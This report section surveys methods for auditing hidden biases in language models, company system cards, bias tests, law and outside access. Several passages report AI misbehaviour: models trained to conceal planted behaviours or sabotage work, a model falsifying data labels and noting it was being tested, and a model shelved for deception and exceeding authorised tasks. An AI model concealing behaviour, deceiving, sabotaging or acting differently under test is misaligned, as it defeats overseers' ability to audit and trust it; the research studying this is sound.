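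Some newer methods are hard to classify as inside or outside testing. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted hundreds of known behaviours in copies of one model. They trained a small addition to the weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. When the adapter is attached to a new version of the same model, it can get that version to describe a behaviour that was not among the adapter's training examples.

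On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. The comparison apparently uses results from before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected and retrained some of their models. Their revised figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looked. An investigator needs access to the weights to use an adapter, but still reads ordinary text.

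The adapter has two weaknesses that matter for natural biases. It often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from its own training examples. It also works less well on behaviours that were in the model before the adapter was trained. In a test of two such behaviours, it described them in 8 to 10% of answers, compared with 22 to 26% when the researchers had planted them afterwards. Many natural biases come from the base model, so they would be among the behaviours that are harder for the adapter to detect.

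Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a fresh copy of Llama, the student, to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to everyday requests. The student picked up the planted behaviour more readily than the tendency not to disclose it. When asked directly, the original models disclosed their behaviours in 22% of answers on average, and the students did so in 65% at their peak during training. A model given three random answers, but not told the planted behaviour, identified at least its topic in 78% of attempts for the students and 38% for the originals.

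These figures cover only document-trained models with the milder concealment training. The gains were much smaller for models with stronger concealment training and for a student from a smaller Llama model. In a control, a student that had imitated an ordinary model also "admitted" two of the 14 behaviours in up to 16.5% of its answers, so a developer would need such a control before trusting a confession. The method is promising for checking a model from its responses to harmless requests, but the researchers didn't compare it with tools that read activations.

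Inside tools are also improving. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool meant to reveal information that a model holds but doesn't include in its output. Anthropic tested it in an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. According to secondary reports, the success rate was 12 to 15% with the tool and below 3% without it. The 2026 trials don't show that either kind of access is better overall. Inside tools seem most useful when a model's output reveals little, and even then most attempts can fail.

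### Planted habits and natural ones

A planted bias usually comes from a short burst of training on one subject, which may leave unusually clear traces in the model's activations. A natural bias can build up over trillions of tokens and several later training stages. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method used to plant a habit affects how easily tools that examine a model's internals can find it. They gave small models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often.

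The training method still made a large difference. The most realistic method mixed the habit into an open model's normal preference training. In every group, this produced the hardest or nearly the hardest version to read with activation oracles and steering. Models that learned a habit by imitating another model were often even harder to read. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained ones. The researchers expect habits from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find but haven't tested this.

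Inside tools also worked better when they could compare a model with its version from before the bias was planted. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own model, but if the base model already had the bias, comparing it with the assistant may not reveal it. AuditBench and similar trials may therefore overstate how well inside tools work, which makes the tools' poor results there more striking. The trials may also overstate how well outside tools work, since a natural bias can be weaker or rarer than any the researchers planted.

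Some AuditBench models also had a flaw that nobody had planted. They would finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this when they had a model review 11,060 investigation transcripts for unplanted behaviours, and it appeared in 20.3% of them. They traced it to the data for the stronger concealment training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in a targeted test. Much as in OpenAI's goblin investigation, a broad review of the models' output revealed the flaw, and inspection of the training data explained it. But an invented user message is easy to recognise, so this success is only weak evidence that the same methods would find subtler flaws.

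These trials also need models with nothing planted in them, because a method that flags every model as biased will never miss a bias. Each AuditBench run ends with ten guesses, and even when one is right, a developer would have to check the others. Some of the guesses scored as wrong might describe real quirks of Llama. In January 2026 Anthropic included clean models in a blind test of a lightweight version of its own pre-release audit. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work, and flagged neither of the two ordinary ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their behaviour. By the calculation behind the rule of three, finding no false alarms in only two clean models is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

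A success rate on planted biases also depends on which ones the researchers chose. Scaffolded text completion scored 58.0% on AuditBench, where half of the models had learned from documents and half from demonstrations. It would have scored about 79% with nine document-trained models for every demonstration-trained one, and about 37% with the proportions reversed. Trials like these can show which tool does better on a particular kind of planted bias. They can't show what share of natural biases a developer would catch, because nobody knows how common each kind is among natural biases.

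## Documents and interviews on checks before release

Methods for finding hidden biases help only if developers use them before release. The main public record of developers' testing is the system card, in which a company describes its safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's recent cards describe many tests of dangerous capabilities and disobedience, but include very little about social bias.

### The bias test in OpenAI's system cards

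OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) is at least 79 pages long, and less than one page covers bias. It describes one bias test, a version of the name-swapping study by Eloundou and colleagues, with GPT-4o again judging the answers.

OpenAI chose the 600 or so prompts because an older model, GPT-4o mini, had often given biased answers to them. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in everyday use. That works only if a new model tends to fail on the same prompts as the old one. Suppose a new model gives stereotyped answers to 0.1% of all requests and is no more likely to fail on the test prompts than on others. It would fail about 0.1% of the test prompts, and dividing by ten would give 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. The test is therefore better at checking whether old stereotypes have returned than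 at finding new ones.

It also covers only gender, although the original study compared racial groups too. OpenAI gives no pass mark for the test, so a reader can't tell whether a bad result would have delayed the release. OpenAI had listed the same test in its card for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, has no bias section. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next flagship's card, has no heading for bias either, but Mowshowitz deliberately skips routine results. OpenAI may still run the name test without publishing the results.

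The cards contain even less about the learned components behind the assistant. OpenAI mentions filtering GPT-5.6's training data for quality, personal information and harmful content, but not whose writing the filters removed. That would be useful to know because Deas and colleagues found signs that such filters disfavour African American English. OpenAI does already read activations in two of its three finished GPT-5.6 models, using classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer on sensitive topics while the model is still writing it.

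One of the GPT-5.6 tests comes close to measuring unverbalised bias. In it, OpenAI checks whether a monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning can tell that the user's opinion influenced the answer. On moral questions where the user suggested an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that the suggestion influenced it, but on medical questions where a patient proposed a diagnosis, it was more likely to connect that diagnosis to its conclusion. The same design could use the user's name or dialect instead of an opinion.

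OpenAI also corrects for a bias in one of its scoring methods. Its health tests can give longer answers higher scores, so on one of them OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

### Tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI has published a separate test of political bias. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the test used roughly 500 prompts on about 100 topics, each written from five ideological perspectives. An automated grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's political tone, expressing political opinions of its own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3.

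OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real responses show political bias. In the *Washington Post*'s test, its model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers. The figures differ partly because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The rest of the difference probably comes from the 30-word limit and what each test counted as bias. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out that OpenAI conducted the evaluation itself.

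*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic makes the same request from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compares the quality of the two answers. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of the pairs, GPT-5 in 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%. Claude was also the main grader, but Anthropic released the test so that others could repeat it with a different grader.

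### Results that can stop a release

Before the flattery episode of April 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress. After the episode, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even if users in an A/B test liked the model. It also planned an additional early phase in which volunteers could try some models.

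Pre-release tests can stop a major model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were deception and failure to stay within authorised tasks, not social bias. OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra that could block even its own staff from using a model.

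When a result is less clear, the company has to decide how much deterioration to accept. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed earlier conversations and forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. It noted the 40% increase but concluded that the model still met its safety standard. Readers can dispute that decision because OpenAI disclosed the numbers. OpenAI gives no comparable explanation of how large a gap it would tolerate in the name test.

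OpenAI's 2025 examples of release-blocking behaviour did not include unfair treatment of groups. The company promised to add flattery tests to its release process, but neither the GPT-5.6 nor the GPT-6 Astra system card has a heading for flattery. It may run these tests privately or report them under another name.

### What company tests leave out

In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten published self-audits: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. They counted 23 tests of bias and discrimination. In 17 of these, the company assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer, or started from an openly harmful setting such as hate speech. These conditions don't match how most people use a chatbot for homework or a job application.

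A common test in the audits uses multiple-choice questions about a text that doesn't contain the answer. For example, Nancy and Donald both stay after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at mathematics. The right answer is "unknown". A model can learn to give that answer and still stereotype people in ordinary writing. When researchers asked for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, a model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student.

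No single story of this kind is offensive, so a classifier that scores each text for toxicity would pass them all. The bias appears only across many stories. If Maria struggled in 80 of 100 stories and John in 20, anyone who counted would notice the bias, and a school that used the stories for a year would expose its pupils to it.

Shieh and Monroe-White also criticise companies for using one language model to judge another. Meta tested Llama on toxic sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI relied on a toxicity score from Google. If the judging model has a bias, the test may miss the same bias in the model being tested. OpenAI's 2026 name test is an improvement in one respect, because it uses everyday requests from users with no bad intentions, but it still uses GPT-4o as the judge.

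Some of the older audits covered groups and languages that the name test does not. Google checked whether PaLM 2 gave people the wrong gender when translating from 26 languages into English and from English into 13 others. Anthropic varied the person's age, gender and race in hypothetical decisions, such as whether to offer an accountant a job.

Most of the models in the review date from 2023 and early 2024, which limits what it shows about current practice. Several of its examples of harm come from Shieh and Monroe-White's own earlier research, and its figure of 17 combines quite different tests, which fit the description "to varying extents". Still, its basic criticism applies to the 2026 cards, which include far more tests for hateful or dangerous answers than for unequal ones.

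### Why teams find bias late

The best-known interview studies of developers predate today's chatbots. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Some teams had monitored their products but had not known which groups to compare, and they learned of serious problems only through customers' complaints or press coverage.

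Such comparisons are harder when teams lack information about their users. McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021) and found that privacy rules and company policies often prevented teams from collecting data on attributes such as race. Paired tests partly avoid this problem because the tester invents the users. But they can't show whether a speech recogniser makes more errors for real speakers of a dialect unless someone has recorded those speakers and noted their dialect.

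Commercial pressure also affects checks before release. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Michael Madaio and colleagues studied 33 practitioners at three technology companies. The practitioners said that business priorities put customers ahead of marginalised groups, and that the drive to deploy systems widely made it hard to compare groups carefully. Interviews can show that these pressures exist, but not how many biases remain at release because of them.

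When a company buys components from another company, both have to test for bias. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that fairness depends on the context of use, so nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a general-purpose model. They propose instead to specify what providers and deployers should each do. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, large gaps appeared only once the prompt described the employer. A model's provider can't test every employer's details, and an employer that relies on the provider's test may never try its own.

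Large developers also depend on users to find problems they missed. In its account of the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. This is a reasonable second check for changes that users can see, but it works badly for slight biases in decisions such as loan approvals.

### What the law requires

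The law gives developers only limited reasons to look for hidden bias before release. The main rules differ in what they require a company to examine and in who can see the results:

| Rule | What a company must examine or document | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data, for biases that could lead to discrimination | Regulators |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation of the data, including methods for detecting bias where applicable | EU and national authorities on request; the public gets a summary of the training content |
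| US federal purchasing rules | Documents about the model; no single required test | The agency that buys it |
| Texas, from January 2026 | No test before release | The attorney general can demand information |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | No test before use | No routine disclosure |
| New York City, from 2023 | Outputs of automated hiring tools, compared by sex and by race or ethnicity | The public, in summary |

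The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring inspection of a learned component's data, but its strictest data rules apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. They cover a bank's loan assistant but not an ordinary chatbot. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act also allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find bias in high-risk systems when other data would not be enough, which addresses one of the obstacles practitioners described.

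The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require a provider to document how it looks for bias in its data, but don't set a limit on how much bias may remain. The European Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model and request access to the model, including its source code. None of the rules in the table requires every developer to examine activations or test a reward model separately.

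American federal rules define bias in terms of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An executive order of July 2025 tells agencies to buy only language models that meet both standards. Vendors can show compliance with documents such as system prompts and evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from requiring them to disclose model weights. A vendor could meet these requirements without testing whether its speech recogniser accurately transcribes African American English.

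Texas prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. A hidden bias is unintended by definition, so this prohibition gives developers little reason to look for one. Illinois, by contrast, holds employers responsible if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. This gives employers a reason to test, though the law doesn't specify how.

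### Access for outside testers

Supporters of outside access argue that a company has a financial interest in releasing its model and may share its testers' blind spots. Independent testers can also find problems early enough for the company to fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a successful case of testing for biological misuse rather than bias. SecureBio received several versions of the model on October 26, including one with the separate biological safety filters switched off, and delivered preliminary findings four days later.

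With those filters off, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, and released the model on November 17. Every version with the full set of safeguards had refused all of these requests, so a tester who had only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model itself. SecureBio found it by comparing answers from different configurations. A bias auditor could similarly test an assistant with its filters on and off to see which component treats a dialect differently.

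Access can also be too brief to support firm conclusions. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, the model wrote that it thought it was being tested. According to OpenAI's published account, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the model's awareness of testing and the short testing period.

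Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. OpenAI encrypts GPT-6 Astra's weights and limits who can use them because the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws. Each outside copy would give thieves another target. Training data and reward models are trade secrets that cost a lot to produce. The most realistic tests also raise privacy concerns because they replay users' conversations. OpenAI uses only chats from people who let it use their data to improve its models, but those people may not have agreed to let outsiders read their chats.

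These objections are strongest against handing over weights or private data, which many bias tests don't need. A reward model's scores alone would still reveal something about it, and a rival with millions of them might be able to imitate the model. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce that risk and still allow a dialect test, which needs only a few thousand pairs.

Independence also depends on who chooses the tester and who can publish the results. A company that invites outside testers can decide which subjects they examine and how long they have. OpenAI could act on SecureBio's findings before releasing the model, but the public could not see them until SecureBio published them on December 2, about two weeks after the release.
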